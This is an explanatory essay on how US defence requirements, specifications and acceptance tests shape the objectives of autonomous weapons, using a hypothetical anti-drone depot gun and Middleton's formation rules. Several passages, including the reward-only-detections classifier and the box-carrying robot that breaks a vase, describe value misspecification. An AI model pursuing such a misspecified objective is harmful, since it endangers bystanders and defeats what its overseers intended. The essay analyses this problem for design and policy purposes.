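# How military requirements documents turn into objectives for autonomous systems

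## What is a military requirement, and how does it reach the engineers?

A military requirement is a written statement of what a weapon or other military system must be able to do. It binds a programme once an authority over that programme has approved it. Armed forces write requirements because the people who will fight with the equipment, the people who pay for it and the people who build it work in different organisations, often years apart. Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, observes that the US defence department has no single definition of "requirement", and that senior officers, programme managers, vendors, testers and users each mean something different by it.

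Requirements used to describe what a machine could do in a soldier's hands, such as how far it shot or how fast it drove, and the soldier supplied the judgement. Without a soldier, Middleton argues, judgement and tactics have to become part of the system itself, so somebody must either write them down or leave them to the builder.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) officially defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". It still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so the classification depends largely on what counts as selecting. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but if the operator specifies only a model of tank, the weapon does the selecting.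 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon pushing AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A system objective is whatever the finished software uses to rank possible actions. It may be a hand-written rule, a priority table, a reward function (a formula that scores a learning program's behaviour during training), a tendency learned in training, or an instruction from a user. Before anyone trains the software, other people have usually written down what counts as a threat, how many misses they will tolerate and which test the machine has to pass. The question is how much of the weapon's goal those decisions fix before the code or training can shape it.

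### From a gap to a number

The American chain of documents is the most public. The first two rows of the table below follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018). The Pentagon has since abolished that process, but any successor must still turn a need into numbers and the numbers into a contract. The rows on specifications follow the Defense Standardization Program's *Performance Specification Guide* (1996), and the last row the 2023 directive.

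| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial capabilities document: the gap and the need | A sponsor, meaning a military service, command or agency | The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, or a body under it | The sponsor, with fresh approval |
| Capability development document: one system, with numbers | The sponsor | The same council or its delegate | The sponsor, with fresh approval for significant changes |
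| Performance specification for the whole system | The government's programme office or the developer | The government | The government, for every major change |
| Specifications for the parts | Mostly the contractor | Mostly the contractor | The contractor, as long as the whole still performs and fits as agreed |
| Operational test plan | The military service's testers | For major programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational testing | The testers, with the director's approval |

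Suppose an army has a supply depot 800 metres from a village. In an exercise, a friendly team flies twenty small drones at the depot, and the guards notice nine before they arrive. The commander wants the depot to keep supplying troops without its defences hurting anyone in the village.

The sponsor turns the commander's complaint into a gap by writing that supply sites lack protection against small drones. The 2018 manual's template for software systems gives the sponsor one sentence to describe a gap, preferably in fewer than fifteen words. Once the council approves the document, the complaint has official standing and a claim on funding. The solution could still be nets, more guards, a jammer or a gun. The document already leaves out the village, because the village was specific to one depot and the document covers supply sites in general.

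Facts of that sort can be kept in the concept of operations, a description of how troops intend to use the system, including who switches it on, where it stands and who else is nearby. Here it might describe one soldier watching the screens for four depots from dusk to dawn. But this description does not bind the contractor unless someone writes its contents into the contract.

Analysts then compare the possible solutions, and the army chooses an automatic gun with a radar and a camera. The capability development document covers only that system and sets figures for it. Middleton gives the example of a requirement that a system detect 95% of expected threats for ten years, and considers it acceptable at this stage if another document defines the expected threats. If the sponsor judges the attribute essential, it becomes a key performance parameter, one of the few that put the whole programme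 in doubt if the system fails to meet them. Each has a minimum value, which is the least the buyer will accept, and a goal value, which is the level the buyer would like. For the depot gun these might be 95% and 99%. The Department of Defense defines the goal value as the point beyond which better performance does not justify more spending. The goal may equal the minimum if a higher figure would be of no use.

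Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2007), an earlier version of the process, the council validated the key parameters and both of their values when it approved the document. The programme manager then copies the parameters word for word into the acquisition program baseline. DAU (2021), the glossary of the university that trains Pentagon buyers, describes this baseline as the fundamental binding agreement between the manager and the official who decides whether the programme proceeds. But when a system missed a minimum value, the council decided whether it was still operationally acceptable, according to AcqNotes' *Capability Production Document*, a reference page on the former process.

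Requirements that a sponsor leaves out of the key parameters constrain the programme less. The glossary has a separate category, "additional performance attribute", for features that matter but not enough to rank with the key ones. The 2018 manual also reduced the parameters that every programme had to consider to the four in statute: energy, survivability, force protection and sustainment. None of these covers which objects a weapon picks as targets. The depot gun's 95% figure applies only to real threats, and nobody has yet written a limit on how often the gun may mistake a bird or a child's toy drone for a threat. Middleton lists a similar case among the dangers of autonomy, in which a counter-mortar system empties its magazine at flocks of birds.

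### What the contractor signs

The contractor builds from a performance specification, which the programme office, or sometimes the developer, derives from the sponsor's document. This contract document states the required results and how the buyer will verify each, without saying how to achieve them. The 1996 guide describes the job as translating the user's operational language into technical language that lets a manufacturer know what the buyer will accept and how the buyer will judge it. The wording has legal force. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-961E*, the format standard for specifications, writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for guidance.

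Middleton holds the contract to a stricter standard than the sponsor's document and says the contract should list the exact threats, with the parameters of each, so that the buyer can hold the contractor to account. The depot requirement might now read: "The system shall detect at least 95% of approaches by the five drone types in Annex A, at a range of 2 kilometres or more, by day and by night, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour." A contractor can price that, and a judge could decide whether the contractor had met it. But this wording loses the word "expected" and most of the ten years' coverage, because the list in Annex A is fixed when the parties sign. If an enemy brings a sixth type of drone two years later, the gun may fail the sponsor's requirement while still complying with the contract.

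The guide gives a simple example of the same exchange. A bidder can do little with the word "rugged" but can design a device to survive a fall of fifteen feet onto a steel deck. The second requirement is clearer, but under the contract any device that survives the fall now counts as rugged, even if a year in the back of a truck would break it.

It is Defense Department policy to leave the method open. In June 1994 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to prefer performance specifications to detail specifications, which prescribe materials or methods of manufacture, in order to lower costs and improve access to commercial technology. One of the guide's examples is a rule on how many layers of steel braid a hose must have, when the user only needs the hose to hold a given pressure. The Defense Standardization Program similarly lets a buyer require that an engine run on a certain fuel,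 but not that its builder use certain materials.

Leaving the method open is sensible for hoses and engines. For an autonomous weapon, "method" includes how the software weighs a probable drone against a possible bird, so a buyer who leaves it open may be leaving the contractor much of the system objective. One example is the decision threshold, the score above which a classifier treats an object as a target. A lower threshold catches more drones but also mistakes more birds for drones. Under the guide, the government finalises the required performance of the whole system, while the contractor normally sets the parameters in lower-level specifications, which depend on its design. The threshold that determines whether the gun fires at a toy could therefore be set in a document that no senior officer has signed. The government can dictate such a figure, but it first has to realise that it wants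 to control it.

### Tests and acceptance

Every line of the specification needs a verification method, and Middleton lists four: analysis, demonstration, examination and testing. The contractor is supposed to plan the pass-fail criteria and how to analyse the results before the tests begin. In the guide's example, a part "must fit securely", and the buyer has to define in advance how to measure secureness.

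For the depot gun, the plan might be 100 flights, 20 by each of the five drone types, with a pass at 95 detections. That figure is the acceptance criterion, the result the system must reach before the buyer takes it. A gun that detects all 80 flights by four of the types but only 15 of the 20 by the fifth would pass, although an enemy who discovers the weakness can fly only the fifth type and get one drone in four past the detector. Chance also affects the result. If the flights are independent, a gun with a true detection rate of 95% passes only about 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% still passes about 6% of the time. The plan also includes no birds or toys, so a gun that raised the alarm at everything that moved would score 100.

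Testers use different measures for different parts of this problem. A measure of performance records what the system itself does, such as the share of flights it detects. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the mission succeeds because of the system, for example by counting the nights the depot keeps issuing supplies under attack. Middleton stresses that this measure has to account for everything else the mission depends on, including other sensors, weapons and command posts. A measure of suitability, such as the share of hours the gun is ready to fire, shows whether troops can keep the system running.

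Testing is divided in a similar way. In developmental testing, which includes the 100 flights, engineers check whether the system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical troops try to accomplish the mission with it in realistic conditions. For example, an ordinary guard company might run the gun for two weeks while an opposing team chooses its own drones and routes. The government, not the contractor, usually checks whether the system is effective in its intended environment. For the depot gun, this is also the first chance since the commander's original wish to consider the village again, if the testers think to include birds, toys and passers-by.

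Acceptance is a formal act in which, by DAU's definition, an authorised representative of the government takes ownership of the goods as partial or complete performance of the contract. The goods are therefore judged against the contract, and if it contains only the 95 detections, acceptance does not depend on whether the depot has quiet nights.

### The word "objective", and what the software pursues

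US acquisition documents call the minimum value the "threshold" and the goal value the "objective". In AI research, an objective is what a program is designed to achieve, and a threshold is often a classifier's cut-off score. An official would read "the objective is 99%" as a level of performance that is desirable but not required, while a machine-learning engineer may read it as a quantity for the software to maximise. Here, "minimum value" and "goal value" refer to the acquisition terms, and "decision threshold" and "system objective" refer to the AI terms.

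Sometimes a requirement fixes the system objective almost completely. Middleton imagines an unmanned vehicle that jams enemy radars and other threats, and starts with a bad requirement that it provide "adequate" jamming of priority threats with minimal transmitted power. This gives no way to test "adequate" or to decide how to trade jamming against power. In the rewritten version, the vehicle must jam at least four threats at once when friendly forces come within 130% of a threat's stated range, following the order of a priority table. A threat whose range already covers friendly forces takes precedence over a more distant one, whatever the table's order, and a directive from friendly forces overrides the existing ranking. A programmer could turn that into code almost line by line, and the software would use the requirement's own ranking of threats.

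The depot requirement sets a score to reach but gives no ranking, so the engineers have to supply one. If they train a classifier with a reward for every drone it detects and no penalty for false alarms, they have followed the contract closely and built a gun that is dangerous to the village. This is value misspecification, a gap between what the people responsible want and what the written or coded objective rewards or permits. Here the gap existed before anyone chose a training method. The 2023 directive calls the possible result an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Because that definition depends on intent, the gun could meet every line of its specification and still produce an unintended engagement.

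## Who writes and approves requirements now?

The American military service that wants a weapon now generally approves the requirement for it too. Until 2025, the more important requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that system ended in August 2025. The Pentagon put a detailed replacement into effect in January 2026, as Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*. The replacement redefined the council's role, gave the services more authority and tied requirements more closely to funding.

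For the depot gun, this changes who can question the 95% figure and who might notice that nobody has set a limit on false alarms.

### Why the Pentagon abolished JCIDS

The Pentagon created JCIDS in 2003, largely to stop the services from buying weapons that duplicated each other or could not work together. A sponsor sent its draft to a gatekeeper on the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The gatekeeper passed it to a board of specialists, and the other services and Joint Staff offices commented on it. Some offices also had to certify or endorse the parts that concerned them, such as the intelligence behind the document. The sponsor then answered the comments, revised the draft and took it to a higher board or the council. Any of these reviewers could have questioned the depot gun and delayed it.

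By official figures, a review was supposed to take 40 to 100 days, depending on the document, but took about 300. AIRC (2024), a research centre that studies Pentagon buying, reports an average of 336 days for the capability development documents of 20 Navy programmes. The essay *Modernizing Defense Requirements for the 21st Century* cites a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. None of the programmes the auditors assessed had met the official timelines, and some had waited more than 1,000 days. The auditors also found that Joint Staff officials did not track how many documents they had validated or consistently measure how long approval took. Figures for the delay therefore come from samples, all of which show reviews taking longer than the official timelines.

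Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the best-known case for abolition. Their paper *Required to Fail*, published in February 2025, put the time needed to validate requirements at more than 800 days. The gap between 300 and 800 probably comes from what is counted, since a programme normally needed an initial capabilities document and then a capability development document.

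In *The Pentagon's joint requirements process must go*, Greenwalt and Patt (2025) criticize the process for its slowness and also for the belief that officials can work down from a broad need to engineering specifications years in advance. They argue that technology, enemies and budgets change in the meantime, and officials spend their effort defending the original number. Their example is the F-35 fighter, whose combat radius came out at 584 nautical miles, six short of the validated figure. That shortfall of about 1% led to nearly a year of argument that reached the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although in their view the missing miles had no strategic significance.

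The story is a good argument against treating a minimum value as fixed, but a weaker one for abolishing the process, because the council could have quickly accepted 584 miles. Greenwalt and Patt would answer that reformers had tried and failed for decades to change such habits. They list five senior officers who each promised to fix the process, and Defense News' *Burn it down experts urge ditching sluggish Pentagon arms process* (2025) repeats their count of at least ten failed reforms. They also say that a validated document came with no funding.

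Special Operations Command, which buys equipment for special forces, had its own approval process. According to AIRC, the command took an average of 157 days to approve a full capability development document, less than half the Navy's 336, and 85 days when it used a slimmer form. The larger saving came without shortening the document, which suggests that the number of reviewers added more time than the page count did. The comparison is loose, since it rests on five full documents and fifteen short ones, and special forces tend to buy smaller things than the Navy does. AIRC had recommended a trial of the faster process for all but the largest programmes, rather than abolition of the existing one.

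### Problems first, requirements later

The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, starts with a ranked list of operational problems, which the joint council draws up without prescribing solutions. An organisation called the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity is meant to break a problem down into technical parts by running experiments with industry and the services. A board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman then matches the highest-ranked problems with funding, some of it from a reserve for promising solutions. The services write and approve their own requirements, and joint review comes only after approval.

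This is close to what Greenwalt and Patt had asked for, which was clear problem statements followed by campaigns of experiments that link existing systems with new prototypes. Congress was moving in the same direction. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reports that the House Armed Services Committee proposed a renamed council that would stop validating "highly specific capability documents" and would study changing threats and the force's future needs.

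Suppose protecting supply sites from small drones ranks fourth on the joint list. Experimenters might divide the problem into spotting a drone at two kilometres, telling it from a bird, and stopping it without dropping debris on the people below. Each part gives them something to measure, and the last two cover concerns that were lost in the depot gun's paperwork. But the experimenters have to choose those parts, and if they hold the trial on an empty desert range, nobody may think to ask about birds or debris.

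The army then writes its 95% figure into the requirements document and approves the document itself. Under JCIDS, a navy officer who thought the document needed a limit on false alarms could object while it was still a draft. Now that officer would have to persuade the army to reopen an approved document, perhaps after funding has begun.

The services were still working out their own requirements procedures in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) is dated 10 July, nearly eleven months after the decision to abolish JCIDS. It cites a joint manual for the new process dated 15 January. So for a while, a service could have the authority to approve requirements while its own procedure for doing so was provisional.

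### An alarm for outdated threats

A service that approves its own requirement can still be wrong about the enemy, and the enemy can change after approval. US requirements practice addresses this with critical intelligence parameters. Each is an adversary capability that a system's success depends on, such as the range of a missile or the frequency of a radar, together with a limit. Intelligence analysts watch the parameter and report a critical intelligence parameter breach if they conclude that the adversary has passed the limit. Those responsible for the programme then have to consider whether the system or its requirement needs to change.

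For the depot gun, the sponsor might choose the speed of attacking drones and set the limit at 150 kilometres an hour. A report that the enemy is fielding a drone that flies at 200 would then force a review, even though the gun still met its contract. This partly makes up for the fixed list of five drone types in Annex A.

The alarm covers only the parameters chosen at the start. If the enemy's new drone is no faster but flaps its wings like a gull, it doesn't breach the speed limit, but the gun may no longer recognise it as a threat. The parameters also describe only adversaries, so none is breached if the village doubles in size or its children take up drone racing, even though the gun has become more dangerous to the people around it. Somebody would have to monitor the assumptions about the village separately.

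### The cancelled memorandum on safe weapons

Under the new joint rules, the services handle some of the certifications that used to be part of joint review. The rules also cancelled a 2005 memorandum, "Safe Weapons in Joint Warfighting Environments". The history behind that memorandum is some of the best evidence for having one service read another's requirements.

Weeks before the memorandum, the Navy's Ordnance Safety & Security Activity described the problem in a briefing, *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005). In September 1994 the aircraft carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* took aboard 53 Army helicopters and their munitions. The Army had packed the munitions in wooden boxes on wooden pallets, which are a fire hazard on a ship. The ship could not take the thermite grenades because there were too many to fit in the lockers from which a crew can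 throw dangerous stores overboard.

In autumn 2001 the carrier *Kitty Hawk* took Army special forces aboard for the war in Afghanistan. Some of their ordnance was unsafe near strong radio signals or had not been tested near them, so the ship had to restrict its transmissions whenever crews handled that ordnance. This reduced the carrier's ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft.

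The Army's munitions may have met every Army requirement, but those requirements were written for trucks and airfields. They left out the ship, just as the depot gun's requirements left out the village. Fixing such omissions afterwards cost money. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity lists a five-year, $22 million programme on operating other services' helicopters from ships, which covered ordnance among other things, and another $1 million mostly to find a safe way to load one type of rocket aboard.

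The proposed remedy was to write safety into the requirement itself. An initial capabilities document would have to include a statement on weapon safety, and later documents would have to list the specific safety features the weapon needed in joint operations. A panel of experts from the services would advise a deputy director on the Joint Staff, who would endorse the document and note any limitations. The working group behind the plan saw safety as managing risk rather than complying with rules, so the endorsement was partly meant to ensure that someone with authority had seen and accepted the risk.

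Part of this protection survives elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) is a manual for reviewing weapons that two or more parts of the department intend to use. The 2014 text, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes a joint review that runs alongside each service's own and includes the authorities for fuzes, ignition systems and software. This arrangement predates the abolition of JCIDS, so it was not created to replace the cancelled memorandum.

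The same text relies on JCIDS documents to state the joint safety requirements, but the services no longer write JCIDS documents. Unless their new documents include those requirements, reviewers may have to assess a design without an agreed statement of how safe it must be when another service uses it. An army that intends to be the only user of the depot gun also need not ask for a joint review, even if marines borrow the gun three years later.

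The examples in the briefing concern explosives that burn, or go off at the wrong moment, among the people handling them. These procedures were not designed to protect the village from a different hazard, a gun that fires at a toy exactly when its software directs. Still, the 2005 plan required whoever wrote a requirement to address a danger that the sponsor had no particular reason to think about, and required an outsider to read the result. A similar rule would have been useful for limits on false alarms.

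### What short requirements leave to others

Critics of long requirements say that they preserve wrong guesses. If the army spends 300 days getting its list of drones approved, the list may be out of date before a contractor sees it, and the sponsor needs the agreement of everyone who signed it to change it. The army would learn things from a trial at a working depot that it could not learn from a committee. For example, soldiers who saw the gun turn towards a heron would realise that they needed a rule about birds. This is probably the best argument for the reform in the case of autonomous weapons, because people often work out what they want when they see a machine do something else.

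The opposing worry is about who decides what the requirement leaves open. "Protect supply sites from small drones" states the problem well but sets no limit on false alarms. If neither the joint council nor the army sets one, the programme office or the vendor makes the choice, and neither has much reason to announce that it has made a decision about villagers' safety.

Experiments can make this worse. A vendor may bring a prototype with a decision threshold already set, perhaps low enough to detect every drone in a competitive trial. If the army likes the result and writes its requirement around the prototype, it has approved the vendor's trade-off between missed drones and false alarms without discussing it.

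Greenwalt and Patt also object to vague documents, deriding the Joint Staff's recent "broad capstone documents you can drive a truck through" and complaining that nobody can use them to hold anyone accountable. Both camps want someone to be accountable for the result, but they disagree about whether approving a detailed document early achieves that.

None of the four standard parameters in JCIDS dealt with the choice of targets, so the depot gun could have gone through a year of review without anyone mentioning the village. The abolition of JCIDS is a greater loss on subjects such as weapon safety, where a specific office had a duty to raise the question. Some autonomous weapons still face a separate check, because the 2023 directive requires senior officials to review them before formal development and again before fielding.

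In Britain, a system's use of AI triggers an ethical review. The Ministry of Defence calls the most important needs in a programme key user requirements, which work much like key performance parameters and could omit the village just as easily. But since November 2024 a ministry-wide directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has also required project teams to assess the ethical risks of an AI system, and defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. A British depot gun would therefore have a named official whom somebody could ask about toys, whatever the requirement contained.

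## Why is behaviour harder to specify than speed or range?

If an army wants a vehicle that reaches 60 kilometres an hour, it can write down the number, and a tester can check it on a track. When the vehicle meets a stalled truck on a narrow road, how fast it should go depends on whether anyone is inside the truck, who is following and what the trip is for. Armies seldom put these considerations in a requirement, because the driver would work them out.

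According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for hardware, power and communications are tractable, but those for autonomous behaviour often are not. In theory, requirements should give one organisation enough information to build an acceptable system and another enough to devise the tests. In practice, the behavioural requirements that testers receive are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

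### What the documents left to people

Behaviour is harder to specify partly because requirements writers cannot know in advance which situations a machine will meet. They are also used to leaving things out. Documents on how troops would use a system covered what people needed to know, and the Department of Defense observes that many assumptions went unstated because "humans can be relied on to infer them correctly". For example, an order to keep formation did not have to say that a driver should break it to avoid running over a wounded man.

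Hardware requirements have gaps too, but engineers can often fill them from a few tests because physical performance tends to vary predictably. An engine that gives full power at 10 degrees and at 30 will almost certainly give it at 20. Correct behaviour is harder to infer from a few tests because a small detail can change it. A vehicle may be right to drive past a parked car a thousand times and still have to stop the next time because a foot is showing under the bumper.

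The number of situations also grows fast. Suppose the right action depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the vehicle ahead is moving, whether its crew is alive and whether the radio works. These combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. At one minute per combination, an author would need nearly nine years of eight-hour working days to go through them all. A general rule covers most of the combinations, but the author still has to find the exceptions without knowing in advance which they are.

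In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Pentagon's testing office, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call this growth the state-space explosion. They argue that statistical sampling will not solve it, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will arise. They also warn that developers will have to explicitly rule out some failures that people's training and common sense used to prevent. Machines that share a design tend to share its mistakes. If an order leaves something out, a hundred human drivers will fill the gap in different ways and some will get it right, but a hundred copies of one program may all get it wrong at once.

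### Too much detail or too little

The Department of Defense describes two ways that requirements for behaviour can go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Sometimes systems engineers who know little about autonomy specify the behaviour so closely that the designer has nothing left to decide. Their rules tend to contradict each other or contain loopholes, since no list of things to avoid can include everything that might turn up. At other times, the writers delete so many statements as untestable or not specific enough that only a broad aim remains, and the designer has to guess what the buyer needs.

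Both faults appear in an example from Middleton. His imaginary jamming vehicle has to travel with the manned force it protects and watch for mines, armour, artillery and aircraft. He starts with a poor requirement, that it "maneuver to and maintain assigned formation position for 95% of maneuver operations". He would accept this in an initial capabilities document but not in anything a contractor builds from. It gives no dimensions for the position, and the 95% could refer to time, distance or the number of operations. If it refers to time, the vehicle could meet the requirement while out of position for half an hour of a ten-hour advance, even if the force was ambushed during that half-hour.

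His improved version consists mainly of these rules:

| Subject | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| Position | Keep 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly manoeuvre vehicle, and 600 to 1,200 metres from it lengthwise |
| Starting and stopping | Start within 10 seconds of that vehicle's starting, and stop within 10 seconds of its stopping |
| Speed and direction | Match its velocity to within 5 metres a second and its direction to within 10 degrees |
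| Return to position | If out of position, start back within 10 seconds, at more than 10 metres a second |
| Warnings | Send a message if out of position, with the reason, or if the nearest friendly vehicle's position is unavailable |
| Jamming | Line up on the best axis for suppressing the threat, without leaving the permitted position |

Another line requires the vehicle to obey the safety rules on manoeuvre and obstacles in a separate document. Middleton considers the new version unambiguous, and a tester could check most of it with a position recorder and a clock, but problems arise when several lines apply at once.

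### When the neighbour stops

Suppose the nearest friendly vehicle has halted and the robot is 300 metres out of position. Because the neighbour's speed is zero, the matching rule limits the robot to 5 metres a second, but the return rule requires more than 10. The robot also has to stop within 10 seconds and start moving within 10 seconds. No program can comply with all these rules. More generally, if the neighbour is travelling at *v* metres a second, the robot must travel faster than 10 but no faster than *v* + 5. That is possible only when *v* is greater than 5, or 18 kilometres an hour, and armoured vehicles on rough ground often go slower.

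The rules can also move the robot further out of position. If the force is moving at 8 metres a second and the robot has got too far ahead, it should slow down and let the others catch up. But the return rule requires it to exceed 10 metres a second, and the direction rule requires it to stay within 10 degrees of its neighbour's heading, so a robot that obeys both draws further ahead.

An experienced engineer would probably resolve the contradiction by assuming that the matching rule applies only once the robot is in position. But that condition isn't in the text, so the engineer has to guess it from a sense of what formations are for, and Middleton's rewriting was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. Even with this assumption, the robot that is too far ahead would have to turn round and drive towards its own column at more than 36 kilometres an hour.

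Other flaws involve no contradiction, so a program that only checked the rules for consistency would miss them. For instance, the rules allow the lengthwise spacing to be either in front of the neighbour or behind it, so a robot meant to find mines could comply while following 600 metres behind the people it protects.

Now suppose a mine breaks the track of the nearest vehicle. The robot stops within 10 seconds, as required. The rest of the force drives on out of sight, but the robot stays with the broken vehicle because it is still the nearest one, leaving the force without its screen. The robot is in position and has its neighbour's location, so neither condition for a warning message applies.

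Staying with the stranded crew may be right, since they may need protection more than anyone else does, but they may also have climbed into another vehicle and left. A human driver would look, or ask by radio. The Department of Defense points out that an action that is desirable in one set of circumstances is often undesirable in another. A complete requirement would therefore have to cover the circumstances as well as the actions.

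The vague version works better after the breakdown because it refers to an "assigned" position, and somebody could assign a new one. The rewritten version replaces that person's decision with a distance from the nearest vehicle.

The flaw would also be hard to see in the test results. Middleton rejects using the percentage of time in position, because it doesn't show how far out the vehicle was or why. He proposes continuously recording both the actual spacing and the spacing the vehicle perceived, which would help an engineer tell a faulty sensor from a sensible detour. But both records would show a perfect formation for the robot beside the broken vehicle. His measure of effectiveness would work better, because it compares the robot's position with the best one for jamming, given where friendly forces and threats are. But somebody has to work out that best position first, and Middleton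 leaves the method to another document.

A halted neighbour is a realistic case. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). In the video, the moving boat hits a wave, rides over the other's foredeck and apparently continues on its course, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). A person with direct knowledge of the accident blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside software. The fault may therefore not have been in any requirement.

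### Why no contract covers everything

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. When a principal hires an agent to do something, ideally they would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice this is routinely impossible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The order states no exceptions, but neither side intends the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the customer to pay for rotten peas.

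Some gaps exist because the drafters didn't foresee a circumstance or thought it wasn't worth the effort to cover. Others concern facts that no court could verify at a reasonable cost. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge settle the point. Sometimes one side avoids a subject because raising it would reveal something it wants to hide. For example, a vendor that knows its classifier confuses gulls with drones has little reason to suggest a clause about gulls.

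People are willing to sign incomplete contracts because courts and custom fill the gaps with unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fee for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A reward function that counts only boxes gives a robot no incentive to avoid the vase.

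A weapons contractor can fill gaps much as the worker does. Its engineers can call the programme office, they have reputations to protect, and they may refuse to build something they think is monstrous. The machine they build can't do anything similar unless someone has given it the means. An engineer who thinks of the stranded crew can write a rule to cover them, but must write it years ahead, without seeing the road.

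Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict which actions people would condemn and penalise those actions when choosing what to do. They consider loading a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether breaking the vase is acceptable depends on the case, and if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody would care. Since they wrote, language models trained on human writing have picked up many implied terms, and most would probably avoid the vase. It is less clear that the models have learned the customs of an armoured platoon, because soldiers pass many of those on by example.

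Adding more numerical requirements may also make the problem worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task may draw effort away from tasks that can't be measured. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a contract that rewards exact formation-keeping could produce a robot that crosses a bare ridge in full view of the enemy to maintain its spacing, where a driver would have stayed low. By this argument, the buyer sometimes does better to loosen or omit a requirement that it could easily measure.

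Someone must also have the authority to decide what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover. Under the economic theory, that authority should go to the party whose decisions in those situations most affect the joint result. In an army, this is often the commander on the spot. But an autonomous weapon may act before the commander knows there is a decision to make.

### Drills, ships and minefields

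Soldiers might object that they improvise much less than this implies. Recruits practise formations, gun drills and responses to an ambush until they can do them automatically, and manuals already describe the steps. If a recruit can learn a drill by rote, a programmer should be able to specify it.

The objection is strongest for missile defence at sea. A ship's last-ditch anti-missile gun targets small objects flying very fast towards the ship, and their speed, height and heading identify them fairly well. The gun's behaviour can therefore be specified in the same sort of quantities as a hardware requirement. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accepts that two such guns, Goalkeeper and Phalanx, have raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes the larger Aegis system as an automated system that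 covers everything "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets.

Sparrow and colleagues similarly say that systems that compare a few sensor readings with fixed limits, as anti-lock brakes do, pose no new difficulty for developers or testers. Behaviour can therefore be specified in writing when a few measurable facts determine the right action and something keeps the other relevant facts from changing.

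Even at sea, people have to tell friendly aircraft from threats. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an F/A-18 fighter for an incoming missile and shot it down, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The jet was returning with others to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* from a mission against Houthi targets in Yemen, and the cruiser narrowly missed another. The Navy's summary of its investigation, which SeaWaves published, lists too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group among the causes, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also cites failed equipment. The crew made the decision, so this was not a failure of autonomy, but anyone who wrote a rule for a machine in the cruiser's place would also have to account for friendly aircraft among the fast objects approaching the ship.

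A weapon can hit the wrong target even in a rehearsed exercise. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* was supposed to fire at a target towed by an American A-6E bomber. The ship's anti-missile system shot down the bomber instead, and the ship then rescued both airmen, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). A Japanese official at first suspected a mechanical problem, but Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reports that Japan's chief of naval operations blamed the crew. Everyone involved presumably knew that the towed target was the one to shoot, but somebody still had to make sure that the gun was aimed at it.

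A behaviour can be easy to write down even when its effects are not. The entire behaviour of a simple anti-tank mine fits in one line, such as "explode under a load of more than 150 kilograms". Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) treats landmines as an exception to the general pattern in which autonomous targeting began in the less complex settings of sea and air. A tractor also weighs more than 150 kilograms, so a farmer's safety depends on a fence, a map and soldiers who turn people back. The one-line specification may be adequate while those remain, but when the army leaves and the fence rots, the farmer loses that protection even though the mine still meets its specification.

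Drills for moving and fighting on land are less complete than they look. A manual can set out the steps for changing formation, but instructors count on soldiers to notice when the drill no longer fits, for instance because the vehicle ahead is on fire. Middleton's formation rules amount to a written drill with no soldier to recognise when it should be abandoned.

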